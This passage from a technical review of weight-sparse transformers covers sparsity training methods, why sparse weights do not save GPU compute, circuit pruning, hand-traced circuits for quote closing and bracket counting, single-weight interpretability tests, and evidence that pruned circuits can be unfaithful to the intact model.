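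| Small attention heads, with 16 channels each | More monosemantic heads, on anecdotal evidence, but slower computation |
| More training tokens | Lower loss, but generally larger circuits |

Gao and colleagues ran many of the experiments with slightly different settings, so the numbers are hard to compare across experiments. The ablations also mostly measure loss, so they show which choices make a sparse model train well but give much less evidence about which ones separate its features.

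### A penalty instead of a fixed count

A drawback of keeping a fixed number of weights is that the set kept changes abruptly whenever two weights swap ranks. Penalising the number of nonzero weights directly is also difficult, because that number changes in whole steps and so has no useful gradient. Louizos and co-authors (2018) instead multiply each weight by a random gate that lies between 0 and 1 and is often exactly 0. The probability that a gate is nonzero depends smoothly on a trainable parameter. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of nonzero weights, or expected L0, which training can reduce along with the prediction error.

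Gao and colleagues compared the penalty with the fixed count on a toy language task. To help the penalty, they started it from a random sparse pattern and kept it from pushing sparsity past a set point, because a strong penalty often set all the weights to zero and ended learning. The penalty still gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity. Gale and co-authors found a similar result on machine translation in 2019. Neither result shows that one method separates features better, but the fixed count lets the researcher choose L0 exactly.

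### Why few connections should separate features

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes training a network with many more neurons than usual, "where each neuron has only a few dozen connections". In a dense model of width 2,048, every neuron reads all 2,048 residual channels. If only 1% of the weights are nonzero, each neuron reads about 20 channels on average. The limit on nonzero weights applies to a whole matrix, so some neurons can read more channels if others read fewer.

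With so few connections, spreading a concept over many channels takes up too many of the available weights. Suppose one neuron detects that the text is inside a quoted string, and five later neurons use this information. If the information is in one channel, the detector needs one weight to write it and each later neuron needs one weight to read it, for a total of six. If the information is spread evenly over ten channels, the same job takes 60 weights, and each later neuron uses half of its 20 inputs on a single concept. A dense model doesn't have this shortage of weights. Gao and colleagues say the constraint discourages the model from distributing a concept over several channels or using more neurons for it than it needs.

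Widening the model strengthens this pressure if the number of nonzero weights stays the same. A matrix with 2,048 rows and columns has about 42,000 nonzero entries at 1% density. If both dimensions double but the number of nonzero entries doesn't change, only one entry in 400 is nonzero and each neuron has about ten inputs. The wider model can still do everything the narrower one could, because it can leave the new channels unused. Gao and colleagues find that widening a model with a fixed number of nonzero weights lowers its loss and makes its circuits smaller.

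*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) gives some evidence that the surviving connections are specialised. The researchers removed single weights, had a language model write a short rule for when each one matters, and tested the rule on new text. About 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from the model of Gao and colleagues passed the strictest test. In the fairest comparison, between a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture and training text, 9.6% of the weights tested passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one.

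### Testing the argument by counting weights

The argument shows that weight sparsity penalises spreading one feature over many channels, but not that it stops two features from sharing one channel. In the two-feature toy model, the shared code W = [1, −1] has as few nonzero weights as separate storage, and larger arrangements can be counted the same way. This analysis is the report's own, not Gao and colleagues'.

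The table counts the nonzero entries of W for several ways of storing features. The last two are arrangements that Elhage and colleagues found in their trained toy models, with the opposite pairs placed along the two channels.

| Arrangement | Features | Channels | Nonzero weights | Weights per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel each | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| One channel each, rotated by 45 degrees | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
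| Opposite directions in one channel, W = [1, −1] | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Two pairs of opposites | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | at least 9 | at least 1.8 |

A limit on nonzero weights disfavors both the pentagon and the rotated code, because both place features at an angle to the channels. It does not disfavor pairs of opposites, however many there are. Weight sparsity therefore favors some kinds of sharing over others, but does not rule out sharing.

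If a third feature shares the channel, as with W = [1, 1, −1], each feature still needs only one weight, but the first two have the same direction, so whenever one is present the output for the other is wrong. That error is proportional to p, the probability that a feature is present, while the error from two features with opposite directions is proportional to p². Training the model to predict well would therefore usually limit this kind of sharing to two features per channel. Two opposite features cause no error if they never occur together. Gao and colleagues found a channel of this kind in one of their circuits, positive for double quotes and negative for single quotes. Whether it holds two features or one signed feature depends on how "feature" is defined.

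Features can share channels far more if each uses two channels instead of one. A model with 2,048 channels has about 2.1 million different pairs, so if no two features use the same pair, doubling the number of weights per feature raises the number of possible features about a thousandfold. A neuron can detect a feature by adding its two channels and subtracting a threshold, so that it is active only when both channels are. It makes a mistake when other features happen to activate both channels at once, which is uncommon if features are rare enough. Gao and colleagues say that a small amount of superposition across groups of a few neurons or channels might be fundamentally advantageous, and this example shows how that could be true even with very few weights.

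Extra width discourages features from sharing channels. When every feature can have its own channel, storing two features as opposite signs of one channel saves no weights and still causes errors, so the training loss favours separation. A model with fewer channels than features must share channels or drop some features, however sparse its weights are. Gao and colleagues suggest that the remaining mixing in their models might disappear if the width, now in the thousands, came closer to the millions of latents in large SAEs.

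This remedy takes a lot of memory with the current procedure. Even when few weights are nonzero, the gradients and AdamW's two moments have an entry for every position in the matrix. At four bytes per number, the two moments take about 34 megabytes for a matrix 2,048 wide and about 8 terabytes for one a million wide, even if both matrices have the same number of nonzero weights.

### Why the zeros do not save computation

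Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. In principle, a computer could skip every multiplication by zero, but GPUs are bad at skipping zeros that are irregularly placed.

Most of a GPU's arithmetic capacity is in its Tensor Cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at a time. On Nvidia's H100, they perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with roughly 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. A block can be as large as 128 by 256, or 32,768 entries. If one weight in a hundred is nonzero and the positions are irregular, the average block contains about 330 nonzero weights. Even at one in a thousand, it contains about 33, so there are almost no empty blocks to skip. The Tensor Cores therefore multiply mostly zeros, and the amount of computation depends on the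 full size of the matrix.

The GPU's ordinary cores can fetch nonzero weights one at a time. Based on the two speeds alone, they should be faster once fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero, but Gao and colleagues find that they are faster only below 1%, presumably because fetching scattered numbers is slow. The GPU also supports a regular pattern with at least two zeros in every group of four weights, but this at most doubles the speed, and the gain in their tests was generally smaller. They argue that even a purpose-built chip could not match dense hardware, because it would need extra space for wiring to connect any weight to any arithmetic unit.

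Training also limits the speedup from sparse weights. For each weight matrix, training requires three multiplications of about the same size, which compute the layer's output, the error signal sent back to the layer's input, and the gradient of the weights. Only the first two use the sparse matrix. The third multiplies two matrices that are not sparse in this sense, and it produces an entry for every weight, including the zeros. Even if the first two took no time, the three together would run only about three times as fast.

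A larger saving would require computing only the gradient entries that matter. But the procedure chooses which weights to keep after the update, so it needs the other entries to determine which weights should join the nonzero set. Gao and colleagues think it may be possible to approximate this choice or spread it over many steps. They also tried keeping moments only for the most important weights, but this always hurt training noticeably.

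Larger models need more computation, and Gao and colleagues report that they are also hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes this as a challenge. When Gao and colleagues announced the work, they said their long-term aim was a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. A sparse model might match GPT-3 with fewer nonzero parameters, but the gap is still large.

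### Attempts to lower the cost

Software for handling irregular zeros is getting faster, but from a low starting point. In *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the first program to beat ordinary dense multiplication on modern GPUs with high-bandwidth memory when about half the weights are zero. It speeds up running a model but doesn't solve the problem of dense gradients in training. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) speed up training, with over 99% sparsity in the MLP blocks. However, that sparsity appears to come from inactive neurons, whereas Gao and colleagues need zeros in the weights.

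The zeros can also be arranged in patterns that hardware can exploit. *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (2026) trains models of up to 1.7 billion parameters whose sparse weights form square blocks, whole rows and columns, or a regular pattern with two zeros in every four weights. The nonzero blocks tend to line up in rows and columns, and the paper conjectures that this reflects how transformers represent meaning. However, blocks are poorly suited to separating features. With 16-by-16 blocks, each neuron receives its inputs in groups of 16, and 16 neurons share each group. A neuron with about 20 inputs could have little more than one group, and many of those inputs might be unrelated to its feature.

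A sparse model can also be made from a trained dense model instead of being trained from scratch. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang et al., 2026) replaces each weight matrix W with a product AB of two sparse matrices. This creates new units between A and B, each of which reads from some input channels and writes to some output channels. The method adjusts A and B in turn so that their product gives nearly the same outputs as W on sample text. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, the errors accumulated and the prediction loss was 3.90. They then adjusted the nonzero values while keeping their positions fixed, which lowered the loss to 3.44. A model they trained with sparse weights from the start reached 3.45 with about the same number of nonzero weights, 26.77 million. The replacement used 20.6 million tokens,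 compared with 2.9 billion for the sparse training.

That is a large saving, but it leaves out the compute used to train GPT-2. The factorised model is also much less sparse than the models of Gao and colleagues, since its 26.77 million weights are about 32% of the number in the original matrices. The factorisation creates 768 units per matrix, so each unit has over 700 connections on average, far more than a few dozen. The result therefore shows that a moderately sparse model can be obtained from an existing one with little compute, but the argument that few connections separate features applies to much sparser models. Yan and colleagues also warn against treating every unit as monosemantic.

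*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) also starts from trained models, with up to 7 billion parameters. It removes all but about 0.4% of the connections that attention makes between tokens, without raising the pretraining loss. This makes attention sparse but does not require zeros in the weight matrices.

In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) limit which features can be active before each MLP block instead of making the weights sparse. At 1.3 billion parameters, they estimate that training takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as training a dense model of similar capability. Much of the extra compute goes to processing more data, since their large model needed 20 billion tokens to reach about the loss that a dense model reached with 3 billion. The estimated increase in compute is far smaller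 than for weight-sparse models, but the weights that connect one layer's features to the next remain dense.

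## What becomes separate in weight-sparse models and what stays mixed

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers can only check indirectly whether weight sparsity has separated them. Gao and colleagues test whether a small part of the network is enough to perform each of several simple tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim test whether a short rule can predict when a single weight matters. Weight-sparse models do much better than dense ones on both tests, but many of their neurons, channels and weights still have no simple description.

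### Finding the smallest circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in Python, each a choice between two next tokens. In one task, the model must close a string with a single or double quote, and the prompts differ only in the opening quote. In another, it must follow a variable name with `.add` if the variable is a set, or with `+=` if it is a string. Other tasks include copying a variable name, indenting the line after a loop, and telling a list from a dictionary.

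For each task, the researchers look for the smallest circuit of nodes and edges that still performs it. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or the point where a layer reads or writes one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads one residual channel and writes to another forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

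The search keeps the model's weights fixed and trains an on/off switch for each node. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training text for every token. This replacement, called mean ablation, removes any information the node carries about the current prompt but keeps its usual level, which later layers may depend on. Training minimises the task loss plus a penalty for each node that stays on. A switch has no useful gradient because a small change in the number that controls it usually has no effect, so the method uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead.

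After training, the method adjusts the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a target loss, normally 0.15. This loss corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 86% for the correct token across prompts. Pruned models are often badly calibrated, so Gao and colleagues also rescale and shift the output scores, though they are unsure whether this step is principled.

The results depend heavily on the search settings. Gao and colleagues tune these with 256 pruning runs for each model and task, and early runs give poor results while later runs do much better. The search also tends to keep a few nodes that have almost no effect. A reported circuit size is therefore an upper limit, since a better search might find a smaller circuit. Learned switches still find far smaller circuits than a simpler method that ranks nodes by their estimated effect on the loss.

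A circuit's size is its number of edges, and the main reported number is the geometric mean of the sizes over the 20 tasks. The geometric mean keeps a few very large circuits from dominating the result. For two circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges, it is 100, while the ordinary average is 505.

### Sixteen times fewer edges

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that had about the same pretraining loss on code. They pruned both models to a range of target losses, and at any given target loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. When they instead ablated the circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the task fell sharply. The circuits are therefore sufficient and necessary under mean ablation, although this doesn't settle whether they work in the same way as the intact model.

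Part of the difference may come from measuring circuit size by counting edges. In a dense model, every neuron connects to every residual channel, so a circuit that keeps 40 channels and 40 neurons that read them has 1,600 edges between them. A sparse circuit could keep the same 80 nodes with only 100 edges, because most connections are missing. A 16-fold drop in edges gives a researcher far fewer connections to explain, but the task may still use just as many neurons and channels.

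Gao and colleagues trained models with between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights. At a fixed total size, reducing the number of nonzero weights (L0) made the circuits smaller but raised the pretraining loss. Widening the model at a fixed L0 improved both. They point out that the larger model is more expressive because it has more places to put its nonzero weights. Specifying those places takes roughly L0 × log N bits, where N is the total number of weights. Each doubling of N therefore adds about one bit per nonzero weight, or about 0.9 million bits for the sparsest model.

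Even the smaller circuits have a geometric mean size of roughly 500 to 4,000 edges, depending on the model. By comparison, the simplest circuit that Gao and colleagues interpreted by hand has nine edges.

Weight sparsity also affects the activations. Residual stream values are rarely exactly zero, so Gao and colleagues measure their sparsity by kurtosis, which is high when most values are close to zero and a few are very large. Kurtosis rises as the weights become sparser. This fits the idea that each channel carries fewer and rarer features, but a channel carrying several unrelated rare features could also have high kurtosis.

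### A circuit that closes strings

Gao and colleagues worked out three circuits by hand in two models, spending about one researcher-day on each. They chose circuits that looked simple, so these are favourable cases.

The simplest circuit closes a string with the same type of quote that opened it. The opening quote may be many tokens earlier, so the circuit uses attention to retrieve its type. At each token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, then averages their values, giving the best matches the most weight. A head can therefore copy information from one earlier token if that token's key matches the query much better than the others do.

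The process starts at the opening token, either `("` or `('`. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects double quotes and another detects single quotes. Both neurons raise residual channel 985, so this channel indicates that a string has opened, whichever quote the code uses. The double-quote neuron makes channel 460 positive, and the single-quote neuron makes it negative.

A later attention head uses channel 985 as its key and channel 460 as its value. When the model reaches the end of the string, the head's query has a constant positive value, so the head attends to the token with the large key, which is the opening quote. It copies that token's value to residual channel 83, and the sign of this channel determines which closing quote the model predicts. The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

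| Part of the circuit | Nodes | Edges leading into it |
|---|---|---|
| The first MLP block reads residual channels 205 and 207 | 2 | none counted |
| Neuron 863 detects double quotes and neuron 2790 detects single quotes | 2 | 2 |
| The two neurons write to channels 985 and 460 | 2 | 4 |
| Attention head 82 reads channels 985 and 460 | 2 | none counted |
| The head forms one key, one value and one constant query | 3 | 2 |
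| The head writes to channel 83 | 1 | 1 |

The query needs no incoming edge because its value comes from a bias. Gao and colleagues tested this simplification on the whole pretraining distribution. Fixing the query at a constant raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of loss), while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147. The constant accounts for about 82% of the query channel's contribution to lowering the loss. The small remainder suggests that the channel also varies in a useful way outside this task.

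The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Because there are so few connections, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand the circuit without seeing any examples of the task.

Channel 83 also keeps its meaning outside the task. On ordinary training text, the head's output to this channel is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and close to zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues say they picked this example because it was unusually clean, and other nodes are less monosemantic.

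### A circuit that counts brackets

In a harder task, the model has to end a list with `]` if the list is flat and with `]]` if it is nested. Gao and colleagues found that the model does this by estimating the nesting depth and comparing it with a threshold.

The embedding of an open bracket writes to three residual channels, and an attention head in layer 2 adds them up in one value channel, which acts as an open-bracket detector. This head's query is close to zero and its keys are constant, so it averages the detector over the whole context. It writes the average to residual channel 1249, whose strength represents the nesting depth. A head in layer 4 uses this strength as its query. When the depth is low, the query is weak, so almost all of the head's attention goes to an attention sink and the head adds little. When the depth is high enough, the head writes a positive value to channel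 1079, and the model predicts `]]`.

An average is an imperfect way to count because it also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose the detector is 1 on every open bracket and 0 on every other token. After ten tokens, a flat list with one open bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has an average of 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. After 20 tokens, the nested list's average drops to 0.1, so the model would treat it as flat.

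Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict two such mistakes and found both. When they put a comment with an unmatched open bracket before a flat list, the model wrongly predicted `]]`. When they made a nested list very long, the intact model wrongly predicted `]`, and its accuracy fell along with the strength of channel 1249. These results support the explanation more strongly than a small circuit alone, because they show that it correctly predicts the whole model's behavior on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit.

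Gao and colleagues also found that dense models of similar capability make the same mistake on long lists. Transformers may therefore commonly learn the averaging strategy, whether or not their weights are sparse, though the dense models could be making the mistake through a different mechanism. Gao and colleagues also report that sparse and dense models have difficulty predicting the same tokens. The correlation between their losses on individual tokens is 0.93, compared with 0.94 between two dense models with different random seeds. But this could mean only that some tokens are harder for any model to predict.

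The bracket circuit is also less separate than its description suggests. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues left out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with a further 1,217 connections, because these seemed to repeat or amplify what other parts had computed. They rescaled two of the remaining signals to compensate. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition, since it treats several components as copies of one even if they also do other things.

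Gao and colleagues tested for redundancy in the attention block in layer 3, which appears to amplify the depth signal from layer 2. Removing the block's output to channel 1249 raised the pretraining loss by 0.004 nats per token, while replacing it with a scaled copy of the layer 2 signal raised the loss by only 0.0007. Removing the final MLP block's contribution raised the loss by 0.000269, compared with 0.000058 for a linear replacement. In each case, about four fifths of the effect was redundant. Gao and colleagues consider the redundancy probably harmless, though about a fifth of the effect remains unexplained.

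The third circuit tracks whether a variable named `current` is a set or a string. When the code assigns a value to the variable, a head in layer 4 copies the variable's name onto the token for that value, such as `set()`. When `current` appears again, a head in layer 6 attends to the earlier token that carries the same name and retrieves the type. The strategy is clear, but Gao and colleagues describe the computation as only partially interpretable, because it isn't fully separated into a few activations that each make sense alone.

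| Circuit | Main parts | Connections to the rest of the network | Could someone trace it without task examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing strings | 2 neurons, 1 query-key channel, 1 value channel | 41 | Gao and colleagues are optimistic |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels, plus 59 omitted channels and neurons | 283, plus 1,217 for the omitted parts | Probably difficult |
| Tracking a variable's type | 4 query-key channels, 3 value channels | 100 | Possibly difficult |

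### Testing single weights

A circuit describes how the model handles one task, but its parts may do other things in other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tested single weights on a broad sample of text. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then used these places to write 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. Each rule is a short Python function that looks at the current token and its neighbours, up to eight positions away.

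To score a rule, they remove the weight everywhere except where the rule holds. Let L₀ be the loss of the intact model, L₁ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and L₂ the loss with the weight present only where the rule holds. The rule's recovery is the share of the damage that it undoes:

recovery = (L₁ − L₂)/(L₁ − L₀)

They then keep the weight only where the rule does not hold, which gives a second share, called the inverse. A rule passes if its recovery is at least 75%, its inverse is at most 25% and it holds on no more than half of all tokens. One weight in the model of Gao and colleagues has the rule "the current token is `import` or `from`". Keeping the weight only at those tokens undoes all the damage from removing it, and keeping it only at other tokens undoes none.

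Limiting rules to at most half the tokens excludes those that score well only by being vague. A rule that held on a random 40% of tokens would recover about 40% of the damage, and its inverse would recover about 60%. Under the limit, a random rule can recover only about half the damage, well short of 75%. But with 100 candidates, the best rule may still have scored well partly by luck, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim retested the rules on ten separate samples of text that the language model had not seen.

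In the sparse models, 85–90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted across the samples. In Pythia-70M, a small dense model, only 47% did, so about half of the apparent variation in interpretability between its weights was due to chance. The strictest measure, the robust rate, counts a weight only if its score on new text passes the threshold and is confidently above the level expected of an uninterpretable weight.

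| Model | Type | Text used in the test | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model of Gao and colleagues | Sparse | Python code | 15.0% |
| Replication on short stories | Sparse | Short stories | 9.6% |
| Dense counterpart of the replication | Dense | Short stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | Dense | Varied text | 0.4% |

Higher figures reported for the same study come from less strict measures. The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31% for the sparse models, counting weights whose rules generalise to new text but leaving out the robust rate's additional requirement. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a conference abstract, gives pass rates on a single sample of new text of 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones. The stricter test removes most of the dense models' apparent successes, which increases the sparse models' relative advantage.

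Since the two models trained on short stories share an architecture and training text, the sixfold difference between them is good evidence that weight sparsity makes individual weights easier to describe. The absolute pass rates are harder to interpret because they changed by up to about 30 percentage points when a different language model wrote the rules, although the four models stayed in the same order. Weights with very small effects are also hard to test because noise can hide those effects, and dense models have more of these weights.

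Some weights may fail because the rules are too simple. One weight in the string-closing circuit reduces the chance of a closing quote while the string is still open. The best rule based only on the current token scored −0.98 for this weight, where 1 is perfect, because a quote mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. Letting rules look back eight tokens raised the score to 0.83. Even these rules can't detect that a string opened 50 tokens earlier or that a phrase refers to a person. The robust rates are therefore likely to underestimate how many weights have a simple role. Even a rule that passes predicts only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

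### Where meanings still overlap

Gao and colleagues report that the circuits still contain polysemantic nodes, especially in more complex tasks. A concept is often spread over several nodes that are also used in other tasks, though much less so than in dense models. Limiting the number of nonzero weights should discourage this mixing but evidently doesn't eliminate it.

A node can also look monosemantic on one task but have other meanings elsewhere. Every prompt in the string-closing task has a quote to close. A neuron that responded to both quotes and web addresses could look like a pure quote detector there if no prompt contained an address. When Gao and colleagues checked nodes of the string circuit on the full training distribution, some kept exactly the same meaning and others did not. They also looked at randomly chosen nodes, after removing dead ones, and found them "somewhat interpretable".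 These inspections were informal, so they don't give a rate of polysemantic nodes to compare with a dense model's.

A neuron's positive and negative activations sometimes have different meanings. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a tool for browsing the neurons of Gao and colleagues' model. One neuron has its strongest positive activations on the keyword `for` and its strongest negative ones on the function `sorted`, so the tool describes positive and negative activations separately. Weight sparsity doesn't penalise two features for sharing a neuron in this way, because each feature needs only one weight, as the previous section showed. Lin and colleagues warn that the tool isn't fully validated, and a single neuron doesn't show how common such pairs are.

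A neuron with one simple label can also combine several conditions. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied a neuron in the short-story model that is active on speech verbs such as "said" and "whispered". It has 86 nonzero input weights, and they examined the 20 with the largest effects. Some of these increase its activation on speech verbs, some reduce it on verbs of thought such as "believed", and others respond to punctuation. The label "speech verbs" leaves out what suppresses the neuron. A digit-detecting neuron in the model of Gao and colleagues has only nine input weights, several of which respond to numbers of different lengths. The weights can have separate roles even when the neuron's activation combines them into one number.

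### Features whose strength matters

Even a perfectly monosemantic node can be hard to explain if how strongly it activates carries information. A node in the bracket circuit has different activation levels for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list. Some attention keys grow steadily through the context, so recent tokens receive more attention. An explanation of these nodes has to cover how active they are as well as when they are active, because later parts of the network respond to both.

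Gao and colleagues measured how much a circuit depends on the exact activations of its nodes by restricting each node to two values, one for activations below a threshold chosen for that node and one for activations above it. They introduced the restriction gradually and trained the two values so that the circuit could adapt, then measured how much the task loss had risen. If the loss barely changed, the circuit depended only on whether each node was high or low.

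Many circuits passed this test, though the results were noisy. Widening the model at a fixed number of nonzero weights generally made its circuits easier to reduce to two values. But at a fixed total size, circuits were easier to reduce when the model had more nonzero weights, whereas they were smaller when it had fewer.

One possible reason is that graded strengths save weights. Suppose a model needs to distinguish three depths of nesting. A later neuron can read the depth through one weight if a single channel has three levels, but it needs two weights if the depth is split across two on-off channels. A strict limit on nonzero weights therefore favours the single channel, even though its strength is harder to explain. Gao and colleagues did not test this, but it would explain why the two measures move in opposite directions.

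In the bracket circuit, the strength of channel 1249 depends on both the number of open brackets and the length of the context, so the same level can mean a short flat list or a long nested one. The model fails to separate these two properties, and its sparse wiring made this failure easier for researchers to find but did not prevent it.

### Why some mixing remains

Gao and colleagues think some mixing may remain because a little superposition is useful to the model, or because their models are too narrow. Wider models could help decide between these explanations. Mixing should keep shrinking as width grows if the models are too narrow, but level off, even with plenty of room, if some superposition is useful. Circuits get smaller in wider models, but this fits both explanations, because the number of edges doesn't show whether each remaining node has one meaning. A better test would measure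 how the share of nodes that are monosemantic on all text changes with width. It would also have to account for dead neurons, which are common in these models and reduce their usable width.

Gao and colleagues also say that width may not be enough, and that full separation may need another inductive bias and further conceptual progress. The test with two-valued nodes is one reason to take this seriously. At a given total size, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but tends to make the strengths of their features matter more, so a stricter limit on weights doesn't improve both. Gao and colleagues suggest expert sparsity as an additional constraint, which would let a model keep more nonzero weights but use only some of them on each token.

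## Whether the extracted circuits match the model's computation

A circuit that performs a task when everything else is ablated may not be the circuit the intact model uses. The pruning search looks for nodes that together give a low task loss, and with thousands to choose from, it may find a combination that works only because the rest of the network is ablated. Drori tested for this in the February 2026 LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* and found several cases.

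### A replication on short stories

Drori trained four two-layer models on 2 billion tokens of short stories. One is dense, with 128 residual channels and 1.4 million weights. The other three are sparse, with 1,024 to 4,096 channels. Between 1 in 500 and 1 in 64 of their weights are nonzero, which leaves 0.5 to 1.3 million per model. Drori regrets not giving every model the same number of nonzero weights, since the difference makes the comparison less exact.

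The models have to complete three kinds of sentence. In the pronoun task, the last word must match the gender of a name, as in "when mia was at the park, she". The second task has two names, and the pronoun must match the first, as in "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her". In the third task, the model chooses between a full stop and a question mark.

On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the reduction was smaller. The 16-fold difference that Gao and colleagues report is in edges, a measure that favours sparse models. Drori counted nodes instead, so the advantage on the pronoun tasks is not just a result of counting edges.

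During pruning, Gao and colleagues fix an ablated node at its mean activation. Drori instead set it to zero because this usually gave much smaller circuits, though one commenter on the post had generally found the opposite. Drori later doubted this choice and suggested that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes instead of about 10 for the simple pronoun task.

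### What went wrong in the circuits

In one test, Drori replaced the answers to the pronoun task with nonsense, so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that performed this task with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so the genuine behaviour was at least easier to find. The nonsense circuit may also contain some genuine parts, since the model needs to detect the gender of names. But the model had no reason to learn the last step, from gender to "is" or "when", so a small circuit with a low loss isn't enough to show that the model performs the circuit's computation.

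In another case, pruning removed the query and key nodes from an attention head that carries the name's gender to the end of the sentence. In the intact model, this head attends strongly to the name. Without those nodes, it attends equally to every token. It still carries the gender because the remaining value nodes are strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere, so the average over all tokens contains little except the name's signal. The circuit alone therefore doesn't show that the intact model relies on attention to find the name.

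Nodes can also change meaning when the model is pruned. One node is positive on male names in the intact model but negative on female names in the pruned one. This change is fairly mild, since the node distinguishes male from female names in both models. A node from the punctuation task changed more. In the pruned model, it is negative on questions and close to zero otherwise, and the circuit uses it to lower the score of the question mark. In the intact model, its activation at the end of a sentence doesn't indicate whether the sentence is a question, so the model can't be using it the same way.

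The last problem was that circuits could fail on prompts that the search had not used. For the task with two names, Drori pruned on prompts where the names had opposite genders. A model can solve all of these prompts either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. Only the first rule also works when both names have the same gender. Drori ran the pruning 100 times on the model with 3,072 channels, varying the random starting point and data order, and kept the 77 runs that reached a loss below 0.15. On same-gender prompts, many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero, while the intact model gave it 0.81 on average.

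Drori concludes that the intact model must use the first rule. It might also use the second rule a little. The two rules agree on opposite-gender prompts and conflict on same-gender ones, so a model that used both should do somewhat worse when they conflict, as this one does (0.81 compared with 0.89). If the model does use both, pruning found a real but minor part of it and left out the main part. Either way, these circuits make wrong predictions about the model. The bracket-counting circuit of Gao and colleagues did much better on a similar test, correctly predicting two mistakes that the intact model makes on unusual inputs.

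### How ablation can create a circuit

A commenter who works on splitting trained weights into simpler parts reports similar problems and suggests an explanation. In a large network, many nodes have effects that cancel each other out. A search that is free to ablate any node can remove some of these and keep the ones they cancelled, which produces an effect that the intact model doesn't have.

Suppose node A adds 4 to the score for "when" after a female name, node B subtracts 4 in the same case, and both are zero after a male name. In the intact model they cancel, so the name has no effect on the score. The table shows what happens if a circuit keeps A but leaves out B, assuming half the names are female.

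| Treatment of node B | Score after a female name | Score after a male name |
|---|---|---|
| Left on | 0 | 0 |
| Set to zero | 4 | 0 |
| Set to its average, −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Set to its value on a random prompt | 4 or 0 | 0 or −4 |

Zero ablation and mean ablation both set B to a constant, and any constant creates a difference of 4 between female and male names, which is enough to solve the nonsense task. If B instead takes its value from a random prompt, the score is 0 half the time after either kind of name, and the circuit doesn't distinguish them in those cases.

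Both constants have other weaknesses. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a node, because nothing in training makes it neutral. An average is usually closer to normal, but it may be a combination of values that never occurs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives the example of points on a circle, whose average is the centre, which is not on the circle. Whether a circuit appears to work can depend on the replacement values. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) extracts circuits by replacing activations with those from an altered prompt. When it tested circuits for one task with mean ablation instead, those from two language models had an accuracy of zero, but one from a third model reached 0.92.

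Normalisation can also make a circuit look better than it is. A transformer divides the residual stream by the stream's overall size before computing its output scores. Suppose ten nodes each add 1 in the direction that favours the correct word, and the overall size is 5. After the division, the signal is 10/5 = 2. If pruning keeps only two of the ten nodes, the signal should fall to 2/5 = 0.4. But pruning also removes most of the other contents of the residual stream. If this reduces the overall size to 1, the signal is 2/1 = 2, the same as with all ten nodes.

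Drori found that the final residual stream was smaller in pruned models, and tried to stop the normalisation from amplifying it. For each batch of prompts, Drori ran the intact model first and then made the pruned model divide by the same numbers. Circuits became much larger at any given loss. They also did better on same-gender prompts in the model with 3,072 channels, but worse in the model with 1,024, which surprised Drori. The difference might be due to luck in the pruning settings, which Drori tuned once for each model and task and then used for all 100 runs. Drori still thinks freezing the normalisation is right but doesn't think it fully solves the problem. Freezing also wouldn't undo the last step of the original pruning method, which rescales the output scores and could amplify a weak signal in the same way.

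### Removal tests and causal scrubbing

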